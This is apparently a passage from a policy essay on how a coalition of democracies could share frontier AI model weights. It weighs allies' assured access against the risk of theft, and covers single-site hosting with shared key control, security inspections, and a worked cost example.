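An owner needs to be able to cut off an ally quickly if it finds a spy there. The owner's government can use the same power in a political dispute or a panic, as the directive of June 2026 showed. For an ally's access to be irrevocable, the ally must hold something the owner cannot switch off, such as a copy of the weights or enough parts of a key to decrypt one. A hostile state can then steal the model from the ally. On this view, any step that makes an ally's access more certain also makes the weights less safe.

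The member with the weakest security adds to the coalition's risk, because attackers will look for it and AI makes attacks inexpensive enough to try on every member. The coalition may be unable to expel that member if it is the only supplier of an important machine. Members with good security would then have to accept the extra risk or do without the machine.

Better models could strengthen this argument. A theft would do more damage, so the coalition would want to share less, while allies would fear exclusion more and demand more control. If automated AI research arrives before the coalition reaches SL5, it will face its hardest decisions about sharing while its defences are still inadequate.

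### The case for one site and shared control

An ally can also protect itself by being able to withhold something the owner needs. If Washington broke an agreement on access to AI, the Netherlands could withhold spare parts and servicing for ASML's chipmaking machines. This threat makes a guarantee of access more credible without creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Cohesion and security therefore conflict less, at least for countries with something important to withhold.

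Other controls work without sending the weights abroad. Allies could pay in instalments, vote on major decisions and hold parts of the key needed to make new copies. Their researchers could work at the site that holds the weights or in guarded offices on its network. The coalition would then have one main site to defend and could spend much more on it than on each of several sites.

Entry standards would address the risk from the weakest member. A country that failed an inspection could still use a hosted model with safeguards, but its officials would not work with the weights or learn the most valuable methods. It could gain fuller access after fixing specific faults. The inspectors would also need to examine companies, because a secure ministry may have insecure contractors.

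In the earlier example, an ally with an alternative worth $4.5 billion could not reach a deal on any of the three kinds of access. Suppose that votes, jobs for its researchers and a secure office made access to a shared site worth $5.5 billion to the ally, and that this access carried an extra theft risk of 1%. The others would need $0.6 billion to cover their expected loss, and the ally would pay anything below $1 billion, so both sides would gain from a payment of $0.8 billion. The deal works only if the ally believes its votes will count, because ordinary hosted access was worth just $4 billion to it.

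That belief is the hardest part to establish. If the site is in the United States, American officials could take it over and ignore the votes. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could respond by withholding supplies, at great cost to their own companies, but New Zealand could not. Smaller allies would need those three countries to treat a broken promise to one member as a broken promise to all.

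A small group of countries with good security and important supplies therefore has the best chance of being both cohesive and secure. Its members would need to settle the terms early, while they can still withhold money or join other projects. Forethought suggests that the other democracies first form a group among themselves and then negotiate with the United States together.
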